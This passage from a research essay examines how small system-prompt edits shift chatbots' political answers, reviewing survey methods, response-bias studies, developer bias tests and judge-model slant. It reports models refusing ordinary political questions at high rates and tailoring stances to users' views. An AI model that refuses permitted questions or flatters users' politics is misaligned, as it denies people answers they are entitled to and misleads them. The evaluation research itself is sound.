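Randomising the order of the requests is still useful because it mixes the two versions of the prompt together. If the experimenter sends all of one version first and the company updates its model halfway through the test, the update will look like an effect of the prompt.

Asking each question in a fresh conversation also rules out order effects, though an experimenter may want to study them. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) does so using pairs of items from real surveys, such as a question about affirmative action for racial minorities followed by one about affirmative action for women. Chatbot users often ask several political questions in a row, and a test made up entirely of fresh conversations doesn't cover this.

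The split-ballot method carries over to chatbots except for its respondents. A pollster who hears yes from 600 of 1,000 people can infer something about the public they came from, because each person has a separate history. If a model says yes in 600 of 1,000 fresh conversations, the 60% describes only how often that one model says yes under that prompt. Another 9,000 conversations would measure that rate more precisely but add no respondents, so a statistical test that counts the repeats as people will make the results look far more certain than they are.

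Giving the model a different identity each time does not solve this. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) had models play shoppers of various ages, jobs and incomes, and showed them rewordings of one message about buying sneakers. They split the rewordings into two sets and compared the sets as though each advertised a different product. Standard tests should have reported a false difference about 5% of the time, but in some set-ups they did so more than 80% of the time. Using a statistical model, Helm and Priebe trace this to rewordings that push many of the simulated shoppers in the same direction.

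An experimenter can still generalise to political questions outside the test, to other phrasings of the same edit, or to other models. The sample size for each is the number of questions, phrasings or models in the experiment.

Models can also fail to answer in their own ways. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) asked people and models to rate the same short scenarios, in nearly identical words. Models with only pre-training often gave no clear rating, for instance by returning several options at once. Models trained to follow instructions did this far less often, though they sometimes refused on the ground that a model cannot make, say, a hiring decision. Refusals can also be concentrated on the topics being studied. Rupprecht and colleagues found that one small Chinese model, Qwen2.5-7B, failed to give a usable answer to 91.3% of the questions about elections.

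Satisficing and embarrassment, which are used to explain wording effects in people, are poor guides to a model's behaviour because a model has no interview to hurry through and no reputation to protect. The explanation that different wordings carry different meanings transfers more easily. Arguments about "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" come from somewhat different writers, and a model trained to predict text will have learned the difference. A model may also respond to features of a question that hardly affect people.

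### The pollsters' tests on language models

In 2023, Tjuatja and colleagues were among the first to test systematically whether language models show the same response biases as people. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), they put 2,578 pairs of questions to nine models, looking for acquiescence, sensitivity to the order of the answers, and shifts in answers when a "don't know" option is removed. The models did not in general show the human patterns, and some moved significantly in the opposite direction. They also reacted to changes that people ignore, such as typing errors. Preference training made models less sensitive to the changes that sway people and more sensitive to those that shouldn't matter.

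In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models. The models tended to pick whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over all answer orders to remove this bias, the models with only pre-training chose almost evenly among the options, whatever the question. Reversing the two answers to the question about sex could make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, appear to represent a population with far too many women.

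Those models are long out of date. Rupprecht and colleagues tested nine somewhat newer ones, mostly from 2024. They took 62 questions from the World Values Survey, altered each in ten ways and repeated every version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. All nine models favoured whichever option came last. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, chose the same answer more than twenty times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first. Paraphrasing a question changed most models' answers more than replacing individual words with synonyms did.

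Larger models gave steadier answers. After a change, the two largest, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-1.5-Pro, often gave exactly the same spread of answers to more than half the questions, while the smallest did so for fewer than 5% on average. Given these results, one could reasonably have expected the problem to fade as models improved.

Evidence from 2026 does not support that. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) essentially repeated Rugg's experiment on ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The questions covered twenty moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save others, and asked whether the model approved of or opposed a course of action, in place of Rugg's "allow" and "forbid". Each question began a fresh conversation, and the models gave 1.35 million answers in total. Almost all of the models ran without a system prompt, and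 none of the dilemmas was party-political, so the results measure how sensitive the models are to the form of a question, not how far a prompt edit would move their politics.

A consistent respondent who says yes to "do you approve?" will say no to "do you oppose?". Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, tended to say no to both. It scored −0.91 on a scale where 0 means perfect consistency and −1 means always answering no, although Huang had fewer usable answers than planned. Huang also swapped the order in which "yes" and "no" appeared, which made it possible to split the score into two parts. A tendency to choose the word "no" accounted for −0.70, and a tendency to choose the last option accounted for −0.21.

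This lean towards no is the opposite of human acquiescence, and it had been found before. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models in English, German and Polish and found that they tended to answer no in English. In the 2026 benchmark that summarises both studies, however, some current models leaned strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no.

GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer OpenAI model, looked almost perfectly consistent on Huang's yes-or-no questions, with a score of −0.08. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and varied which letter stood for which answer and which came first. With the effects of letter and order balanced out, Luna still preferred to affirm whatever the question proposed, by 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull. This preference is much closer to what pollsters mean by acquiescence, and it was the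 largest hidden bias of the ten models. The yes-or-no test missed it, ranking Luna among the best and Sonnet 4.5 worst. Comparisons between these models changed with the form of the question, as they did for Schuman and Presser's respondents.

A consistent score can also mean only that the model had made up its mind about the items in the test. Huang describes the chance of a given verdict under two opposite framings as

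$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's underlying position on the dilemma, $m$ is how far the framing pushes it, and $s$ is small for a model that commits firmly and large for one that wavers. Take $m = 0.2$ and $s = 0.1$. On a dilemma where the model's position is strong, say $\theta = 0.6$, the two framings give 99.97% and 98.2%, and an experimenter would conclude that framing hardly matters. On a close one, with $\theta = 0.1$, they give 95% and 27%. The push is identical in both cases. A sample of the public rarely agrees so completely that a wording effect has no room to show, but a single model often does. A political test made up of questions on which the model never wavers could miss a real effect of an edit to its system prompt.

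Letting the models answer in their own words avoided many of these problems. Huang asked them what they would do in each dilemma and used judge models, which are language models that score other models' answers, to record the decision. Two judges from different companies both found a clear commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 answers, and they never recorded opposite decisions. The recorded positions also agreed closely with ratings the same models had given on numerical scales.

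## What makes a wording change small

Replacing "allow" with "forbid" in Rugg's poll changed one word and moved the result by 21 points. An edit to a system prompt can be small because it changes few words, because it barely changes the meaning, or because its writer expects it to have little effect. An edit that is small in one of these senses is often not small in another, so researchers studying small edits have to state which sense they mean.

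### Words, meaning and intention

The easiest way to measure a wording change is to have software count the words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version of a prompt into another. But this count is a poor guide to how much else has changed. In the prompt for Harbour, the invented news assistant, deleting two words turns "do not take a side" into "take a side". An editor could also rewrite every sentence of that prompt without changing its instructions.

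A workable test of whether two versions of a prompt have the same meaning is whether every answer that obeys one also obeys the other. "Keep answers under 100 words" and "Never write 100 words or more" pass. But this test covers only instructions, and a sentence such as "Many of our readers distrust the mainstream media" contains information instead. Two versions are equivalent only if they give the model the same instructions and the same information.

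A wording change can be small in the sense that the editor meant to change little. Someone who bans commas presumably wants only fewer commas. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added bans of this kind to 40 requests for explanations, advice and comparisons. In side-by-side ratings, the comma ban made one small Meta model's answers 27% less comprehensive and a small Qwen model's answers 61% less. Across eight such bans, three models kept only about half of the factual claims in their unrestricted answers. Ten human raters who did not know which answers were restricted also found content missing. When the models answered freely first and then rewrote the result, they recovered most of the length, so they were able to write full answers without commas. All seven models in the study were small or fairly old and the requests weren't political, so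 the percentages may not carry over to current chatbots.

A change can also reverse a question's meaning without changing the model's answer. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71% of cases when "not" was added to the question. For example, a model asked what is not the capital of Spain might still answer "Madrid".

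### Seven grades of edit

The table ranks edits by how much political content they add, with an invented change to Harbour's prompt for each.

| Grade | Edit to Harbour's prompt | What the editor wants |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Turn the three sentences into a bulleted list | A tidier file |
| Paraphrase | "Do not take a side" becomes "avoid taking a side" | Smoother wording |
| Change of tone | Add "Write in a warm, friendly voice" | Friendlier answers |
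| Politically loaded label | In a line about the site's help page, "undocumented immigrants" becomes "illegal immigrants" | Consistent house style |
| Added permission | Add "You may make claims that offend some readers if the evidence supports them" | Fewer evasive answers |
| Instruction to take a side | Replace the neutrality rule with "On housing, argue for rent caps" | Support for rent caps |
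| Full persona | Make Harbour "a lifelong conservative who distrusts government" | A conservative voice on every subject |

The first five count as small edits here because they change few words and none of them tells the model which position to take. Even the lowest grades aren't always harmless. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites earlier work in which prompt formatting alone changed performance by up to 76 points on one set of tasks. Those tasks tested ability, and a misplaced separator can lower a model's score on such tests without changing the positions it takes.

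Prompts that look like exact paraphrases also often differ slightly in meaning. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested models by having them rank genes from the same table under two similar prompts. Some models produced nearly identical lists under both prompts, while others produced lists that hardly overlapped, even when each prompt gave stable results on its own. Because the prompts differed slightly in emphasis, the models whose lists changed may have been oversensitive to wording, or they may have correctly followed two slightly different requests.

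An instruction to argue for rent caps isn't a small edit, even though it is only a few words long, because it is a direct request for the shift that the study is meant to detect. It is still useful as a comparison for subtler edits. If the instruction moves an answer by two points on a five-point scale and a loaded label moves it by half a point, the label has a quarter of the effect.

Adding a persona is an even larger change. One sentence can imply a position on dozens of issues, so a model whose answers stay the same has ignored its instructions. Kröger and Barkett compared Grok 4's original system prompt with a version they rewrote to reflect a conservative Christian worldview. Such experiments measure steerability, which is how far a model's answers shift when it is told to change them. A highly steerable model may still give the same answers after a change of label.

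### Hard cases

If an editor changes "We forbid endorsements of candidates" in Harbour's prompt to "We do not allow endorsements of candidates", the change is a paraphrase, because the same answers obey both versions.

Poll answers differ depending on whether a question uses "forbid" or "allow". *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* attributes this gap to people translating similar attitudes into different answers under the two verbs. That explanation doesn't apply directly to a system prompt rule, because the rule is not a yes-or-no question.

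With models, the greater risk is the word "not". *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) reports that open-source models disagreed 80% of the time with the statement that people in a dilemma should not rob a store. When the statement was worded positively, they answered about the same as commercial models. If Harbour endorses candidates when its prompt says "do not allow" but not when it says "forbid", the model has made an error that can be explained without political bias.

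"Illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants" refer to much the same people, but the adjectives and nouns both differ in meaning. "Illegal" stresses a broken law, while "undocumented" stresses a missing document. "Immigrant" suggests someone who has come to stay, while "migrant" can include someone who comes for a season. A clean test would change the adjective and the noun separately.

*“Illegal,” “Undocumented,” or “Unauthorized”* (Merolla, Ramakrishnan and Haynes, 2013) reports a survey experiment in which the choice among these adjectives made little difference to people's support for legalisation, despite the arguments over it. The exception was immigrants and their children, who became more supportive when they read "illegal". Descriptions of the policy itself had a fairly strong effect, even when they differed by only a few words.

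In YouGov's *What Americans think about immigrants depends on how you ask*, 20% of respondents had a favourable opinion of "illegal immigrants" and 13% of "undocumented immigrants". Campaigners on either side would expect the opposite, though a seven-point gap is close to what chance could produce in samples of that size. When YouGov instead asked people how many groups on a list they viewed favourably, without asking which ones, the gap shrank to two points, too small to distinguish from zero.

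For Harbour, the change of label is a small edit but not a paraphrase. If Harbour's answers on border policy become harsher as a result, the edit has done more than a house-style rule required.

Permission to be politically incorrect widens the range of answers a chatbot may give, whereas most instructions narrow it. Everything Harbour wrote before the edit still complies, so it isn't disobeying if its answers stay the same. xAI gave Grok a permission of this kind, on condition that the claims had good support.

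"Politically incorrect" also suggests a political direction, because people mostly use the phrase for claims that offend the left. An experimenter can separate this slant from the permission to be blunt by testing a mirror image, such as "Do not shy away from claims that offend conservatives." The two lines function as permissions if both make answers blunter without changing their average position, and as requests for a slant if they push answers in opposite directions.

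An instruction to be brief can make a balanced answer one-sided. Suppose Harbour's answer on rent caps makes three points in favour and then three against. To get shorter answers, an editor cuts the prompt's word limit from 100 to 40. The new answer makes two points in favour and none against, so it now argues for rent caps.

Asking a chatbot for short answers seems to affect more than their length. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, gave 17 models either a neutral system prompt or one requesting short answers, then asked them questions, some based on satire and other false stories. One question asked which country would send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a far-right party, won the elections. The request for brevity significantly changed the results of 11 models and lowered resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. The study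 used several wordings of each kind of prompt, so a single odd phrase probably didn't cause the effect. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave no room to justify rejecting a false claim. *Phare* did not test whether brevity favours one political side, which would depend on whose points a model tends to put last.

### Intended effects, side effects and overshoots

The changes that follow an edit fall into three groups. An *intended effect* is a change the edit was meant to produce, such as the drop from 100 words to 40. A *side effect* is a change in something the edit did not address, such as the missing arguments against rent caps. An *overshoot* goes in the intended direction but too far. If Harbour is given permission to offend, bluntly reporting unwelcome evidence on rent caps is an intended effect, but insulting tenants is an overshoot.

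A wording change can have side effects that a company's own tests miss. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line that the company added to the system prompt of its programming tool in April 2026. The line limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between the model's actions to 25 words. Several weeks of internal tests found no harm. After users complained about quality, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The company withdrew the line four days after releasing it. A similar rule about length could also affect a model's political answers, which companies may test less often than programming.

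Sorting changes into these groups requires knowing what the editor wanted, and outsiders usually don't. Timoneda ran the same scripted conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and with Grok 4.3 in July. The content of Grok's answers on abortion had changed considerably, and the newer version was more willing to answer conservatives. Timoneda could not tell from the data whether xAI had intended this. Experimenters who write their own edits can avoid the problem by recording, before the first test, which answers should change, in which direction and how far.

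### When sensitivity is a fault

People who build products on a chatbot need its answers to change with the system prompt. A debating society may want an assistant that argues for the motion, and a school may want one that won't give opinions. A shift in the answers is therefore a fault only if the edit didn't call for it, or if the answers shift further than the edit called for.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adopts a similar principle. The company's models may adjust tone and style on a hint, but only an explicit instruction should override truthfulness and objectivity, which should not "quietly drift based on vibes". Harbour would fail that standard if a friendly voice made it favour rent caps, but not if it favoured them because it was instructed to.

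Vague edits are harder to judge. The instruction "On political questions, be direct" requires a position but doesn't specify which. If Harbour then favours the left on thirty questions out of forty, whoever wrote the edit intended it to take positions but not to lean left. The lean probably came from the model's training, and the edit exposed it by removing a rule that had hidden it.

A serious objection to judging a model by its instructions is that the user can't see them. A reader who asks Harbour about rent caps sees only the answer, and can't tell whether the assistant weighed the evidence or the publisher ordered it to support rent caps. A more obedient model is therefore more useful to a publisher that wants to persuade readers without their knowledge.

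AI companies and the US government have partly accepted this point:

- Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) directs the model to assume that users may not see the instructions of the business deploying it. Claude should follow odd instructions that have a plausible business reason, but businesses may not turn it against its users' basic interests. Whether a quiet political slant works against a reader's basic interests is open to argument.
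- OpenAI promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity intentionally in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise does not extend to other companies that build on its models.
- An executive order from the White House (2025) on the government's use of AI bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

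The executive order comes closest to answering the objection, because it makes visibility the test. Harbour's hidden instruction is a problem because readers don't know about it. Publishing the instruction would fix that, but making the model less obedient would not. I therefore think the objection is right about what publishers owe their readers, but it doesn't show that obedience is a defect in the model. Still, readers are exposed to the whole shift in the answers, whether or not the edit requested it, so a study should report the total shift as well as the part the edit did not request.

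### POLI-SHIFT

The best evidence on politically loaded labels comes from the POLI-SHIFT experiment in *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026). The experiment tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some topics applied to only one or two countries, so there were 23 combinations of topic and country. Seven models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained network. The other three, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, were closed.

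The experiment changed the wording of political questions in two ways. In the *contested terms* condition, the two versions of a question were about the same policy but used the terms of opposite sides. For example, one version asked whether the UK should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other used "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation" instead. In the *premise* condition, the two versions contained opposing claims, for example that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits in one, and that immigration lowers wages in the other.

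The models answered each version five times, both on a five-point agreement scale and in writing, with a limit of 50 words. Three judge models scored the written answers without being shown which model or condition produced them. On a sample of 200 answers, the median of the three scores was within one point of the human rating 95% of the time.

Every model moved towards the side whose language the question used, both for contested terms and for premises. On a scale where one point is the distance from "neutral" to "agree", the average gap between the two versions was 0.74 points for contested terms and 1.14 for premises. Contested terms had the most effect on Gaza (1.10 points) and gun control (1.01), and the least on immigration (0.28), where the wording has also had little effect on people.

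Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also counted how often a change of terms reversed the side that a model supported:

| | Scale of agreement | Written answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

The three closed models differed widely, although on average they were four times as steady as the open-weight models. On the scale of agreement, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, nearly as often as the average open-weight model, while the other two did so in at most 0.9%. The rate for written answers from open-weight models also ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%, depending on the judge.

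The 0.74 points are not purely an effect of wording. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues don't claim that the paired terms are strict synonyms. A language model proposed the pairs, and the researchers checked whether they looked right. "Unprovoked" is a claim about who started the war, and a model may reasonably be more willing to help the victim of an unprovoked attack. The premise result has even less to do with wording, because the two versions make different factual claims, and a model could agree with one and reject the other based on the evidence.

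POLI-SHIFT also changed the user's question, not the system prompt. Loaded words in a question are a clue to what the user believes, and models tend to go along with users. In a separate condition, answers differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points depending on whether the user's stated identity was "liberal" or "conservative". The same words in a system prompt would be a clue to what the publisher believes, and the model may give that more or less weight. The experiment is good evidence that political vocabulary can move current models in a predictable direction, but 0.74 points is not an estimate of how far a label in Harbour's prompt would move them.

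### Checking that two wordings are equivalent

Researchers need better evidence than their own impression to call an edit a paraphrase, because whoever wrote both versions knows what they were supposed to mean. There are several ways to check whether the two versions mean the same thing.

Raters who don't know the purpose of the study read both versions in random order. For each pair, they judge whether an answer could obey one version and break the other, and whether either version suggests its writer's political views. The raters should come from across the political spectrum, because a label that one side finds neutral may strike the other as propaganda. If conservatives and progressives disagree about a pair, it belongs in the "loaded label" grade.

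In back-translation, one translator puts each version into another language, and a second translator, who has not seen the originals, puts it back into English. Differences that remain after both steps are probably differences in meaning. If no differences remain, that is weaker evidence that the versions mean the same thing. For example, "illegal" and "undocumented" might both come back as "without papers" if the other language has only one common term, even though the English words carry different associations.

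A placebo edit has about the same length and position as the real edit but no political content. For "Many of our readers distrust the mainstream media", a reasonable placebo is "Many of our readers use the mobile site." If both sentences move the answers on immigration by the same amount, the political content of the real edit did not cause the shift. Placebos show how much movement to expect from any added sentence, but they do not test meaning directly.

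Placebos need checking as well. "Many of our readers live in the countryside" would be a poor choice, because rural voters in many countries lean to one side. Even plain prompts can contain instructions that affect answers. Kröger and Barkett's list of neutral prompts includes "You are a helpful assistant", but also one instructing the model to respond "concisely and accurately". Given Phare's results, researchers should not assume that a request for concise answers is neutral. Using several placebos reduces the risk that one bad choice will distort the comparison.

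## What counts as a political or extremist shift

An experimenter comparing two versions of a system prompt needs a rule for scoring the answers. A chatbot's political behaviour can change in at least five ways, and an edit can cause one of these changes without the others.

| Outcome | What the scorer records | A possible change in Harbour's answers on rent caps |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | Which side the answer takes, and how strongly | From mildly for a cap to mildly against |
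| Willingness to answer | Whether the answer takes a position, or does the task, at all | From a recommendation to "I can't comment on local politics" |
| Depth of help | How much detail, evidence and effort the user gets | A full letter for supporters of the cap, three bullet points for opponents |
| Tone | Warmth, scorn, moralising, loaded verbs | Supporters "explain" and opponents "claim" |
| Factual accuracy | Whether the checkable statements are true | A wrong figure for rents in a city that has a cap |

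Suppose Harbour is running on the prompt that tells it to be direct, and an editor adds "Take care with contested local issues." Before the edit, Harbour answers a question about rent caps with "A cap tied to inflation, with an exemption for new buildings, would be a fair compromise." After the edit, it answers the same question with "I can't take a position on this. The council's website sets out both sides." On a five-point scale from strongly against to strongly for, the compromise scores 3. Timoneda notes that researchers typically give refusals the midpoint, so the refusal also scores 3.

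Leaving refusals out of the average doesn't solve the problem. If Harbour took a position on 95 of 100 such questions before the edit and on 30 afterwards, but its answers still average 3, the stance score doesn't change even though most readers no longer get an answer. Refusals can also favour a side, for example if Harbour keeps writing letters to the council for opponents of the cap but starts declining to write them for supporters.

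A change in a chatbot's accuracy is easy to confuse with a change in its stance. In the New York Times replay, Grok went from declining to judge political violence to wrongly blaming the left, so its willingness to answer and its accuracy changed along with its stance. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, which tests chatbots on known falsehoods, separates false answers from non-answers by sorting replies into debunks, non-responses and misinformation. A stance scale also needs a different target for each topic. Before collecting any data, Timoneda set the neutral range for abortion at 4 to 6 out of 10, but set the target for climate change at 10, the scientific consensus, so an edit that moves climate answers from 10 to 5 makes them less accurate rather than more balanced.

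### Forced choice and open text

Early studies of models' politics mostly used questionnaires. A popular one, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that ten of the twelve earlier studies using the test had instructed the model to pick one of the four answers.

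When they left that instruction out, four of their ten models never picked an option, and even the most compliant of the ten picked one for only about three-quarters of the statements. In a sample of 100 replies without a choice, 63 argued both sides, 22 argued one side and 6 were outright refusals. They then tried increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. One Mistral model complied every time, the GPT-4 models almost never did, and the Llama 2 models stopped complying when the threats began. The results of a forced questionnaire therefore partly reflect how readily a model complies with the instruction to choose.

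Röttger and colleagues also had two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, write blog posts and opinion pieces about the same statements. On 19 statements for one model and 23 for the other, the model usually agreed in the multiple-choice format but usually disagreed in its own prose. No statement went the other way. The writing task also required a clear stance, so freedom to abstain can't explain the difference. Because some statements lean left and others right, the one-way pattern suggests that the format made the models more likely to agree when choosing from a list, or more likely to disagree when writing an essay. The political result still changed, with 67% of GPT-3.5's changes and 70% of Mistral's on economic statements going from left to right.

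Those models are obsolete, but later studies have also found that the choice of test affects the result. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), Barmettler gave models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, and they leaned left in 9 of 13 policy areas. On real Swiss referendums, the same models mostly sided with centrist parties, and two voted no whatever the political direction of the proposal. Barmettler suggests that models agree with progressive principles until a ballot text spells out the costs. The two tests differ in content as well as format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the format while keeping the subject the same. A Mistral model was the most biased of three models when it had to choose an option and the least biased when it answered freely.

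*The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that the left lean in earlier studies may be an artefact of forcing a choice, because the model it tested completed open sentences with a balanced list of views. That may be right about what most users see, but people do tell chatbots to answer yes or no, and those answers are also part of a model's behaviour. Researchers also disagree about which way the format distorts results. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study in which models' apparent opinions became closer to random after corrections for answer order, another in which cultural effects grew once models could answer freely, and a third that found the formats fairly consistent.

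*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends forced choice as a consistent and tractable basis for large comparisons, and a program can record the chosen option without anyone having to interpret it. In a split-ballot test, both arms use the same format, so any distortion that is equal in both cancels out, but it won't be equal if the edit changes how the model handles the format. An instruction to "be direct" might make Harbour pick an option where it used to decline, which would look like a new political lean. Open text is the better main measure for that reason, and because it is what users read. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used both formats in POLI-SHIFT, partly because agreement scales are prone to acquiescence.

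### How developers score political answers

Anthropic and OpenAI score open text, in different ways. For Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published in November of that year, the company wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in a pair come from opposing sides, for example about Democratic and Republican health policy, and the tasks range from persuasive essays to jokes. A judge model scores three things:

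- Even-handedness: whether both requests get equally detailed, engaged and well-supported help.
- Opposing perspectives: whether the answer acknowledges the other side.
- Refusals: whether the model declines the task.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. All six models have since been replaced. The Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while Gemini and GPT-5 ran without one, so the ranking compares combinations of model and prompt.

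A model could get a perfect score for even-handedness by writing equally slick propaganda for whichever side asks. An edit that made both essays in each pair equally worse would not change the score. The score is also a poor measure of where a model leans when the user gives it no side to argue, because every request comes from one side or the other.

OpenAI published its own test in October 2025, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, on five axes: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, and refusing without good reason. The older models' worst score was 0.138, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than its predecessors.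 Strongly charged liberal prompts made answers less objective than strongly charged conservative prompts did.

Because the judge in this method reads one answer at a time, it can miss a slant that shows only when answers are compared. For example, Harbour might describe one candidate's record with two caveats and a rival's with none, though each description may be defensible alone.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Center for AI Safety, bases its measures on comparing a model's answers to the same request about two paired subjects. When asked to attack Christianity, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm. When asked to attack Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique. The test set has 50 such pairs, including Obama and Reagan, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. The study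 combines each pair with 20 request templates, which ask how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is, to produce 1,000 paired queries.

*Sentiment Consistency* compares the two answers in a pair for differences in rhetoric, using a catalogue of 38 techniques such as selective caveats and loaded verbs. *Helpfulness Consistency* scores each answer separately for how fully it does what the user asked. A model that hedges everything does well on sentiment and badly on helpfulness, and a model that writes whatever the prompt invites does the reverse. Adding Anthropic's published even-handedness prompt to Claude raised the sentiment score and lowered the helpfulness score, so a study with only one of them would have misjudged that edit. Phan and colleagues also ran Anthropic's public pairs on several of the same models:

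| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

Three models score about 90% on one measure of fairness and about 40% on another. DeepSeek ranks first of the five in helpfulness by the Center's measure but fourth by Anthropic's.

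Helpfulness Consistency can miss favouritism because it averages the scores of all the answers. A model that fully helps one side and refuses the other gets the same 50% as a model that half helps both, so experimenters should also compute the gap between the sides. Requiring identical rhetoric also assumes that the two subjects deserve it. One pair matches Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist, and an accurate account of the two would not be symmetrical.

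### Judge models and their slant

All these scores depend on a judge model, which has its own political lean. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested for this by having three judges from different companies score three control answers, one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one balanced, on a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The judges gave the balanced answer 15.5 on average. Seven of the eight models in the study scored between 25 and 39, so if 15.5 is the judges' true neutral point, roughly 40 to 60% of those models' apparent lean comes from the judges. A single balanced answer is weak evidence for that correction, but it is enough to cast doubt on the raw scores. The judges agreed closely with one another, but this does not make the scores more reliable if they share the same lean.

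A constant error of 15.5 points would cancel out in a comparison of two prompts, but an error that changes with the edit would not. If an edit makes Harbour blunter and the judge scores blunt answers as further right, its scores will show a political shift that people might not see.

Judges can also apply the same instructions differently. In the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 regraded a sample that Claude had scored. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer called the issue complex without doing the requested task, while Claude failed them. The two judges differed most over Llama 4's answers. Across the whole evaluation they agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% in a similar exercise with human graders. Agreement with people can be much weaker. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average of three judges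 correlated with human ratings of political lean at only 0.63, though this was on the answers the judges disagreed about most.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, took several precautions that also apply to prompt tests. It used a judge model from a company whose models were not in the test, had a second judge rescore everything, and checked whether hiding the countries' names changed the scores. Experimenters should also fix the judge's instructions before the test begins, because the judge is a prompted model too, and small changes to its prompt can shift its scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports such shifts after reordering the scoring rubric or relabeling the points on the scale.

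### Timoneda's audit of six models

Timoneda's audit, published in September 2026, shows most clearly what an average stance can hide. In each of the 7,500 conversations, the scripted user revealed a view over several turns, asked the test question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza. On abortion, the users ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and some revealed no view. Each combination of model, topic and user type had 50 conversations. Timoneda used the companies' developer interfaces or ran the models locally, so the audit tested the models outside the apps that the public uses.

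Two judge models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, classified each answer as taking a position, stating one side as plain fact, or refusing. Answers that laid out both sides without endorsing either counted as refusals. Only answers that weren't refusals got a stance score, which for abortion ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

| Model | Refusals on abortion | Answers that took a position |
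|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | Averages from 4.82 to 8.40 depending on the user, higher for liberals |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | Averages from 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | Averages from 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | Averages from 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate, and nearly three-quarters of them to strong conservatives |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

Scoring refusals as 5 makes every model except GPT-5.5 look centrist. Gemma looks centrist because it refused everyone. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and 3% of those to everyone else. DeepSeek rarely took a position, but when it did, it favored a near-total ban in its answers to strong conservatives and gave most other users a liberal answer.

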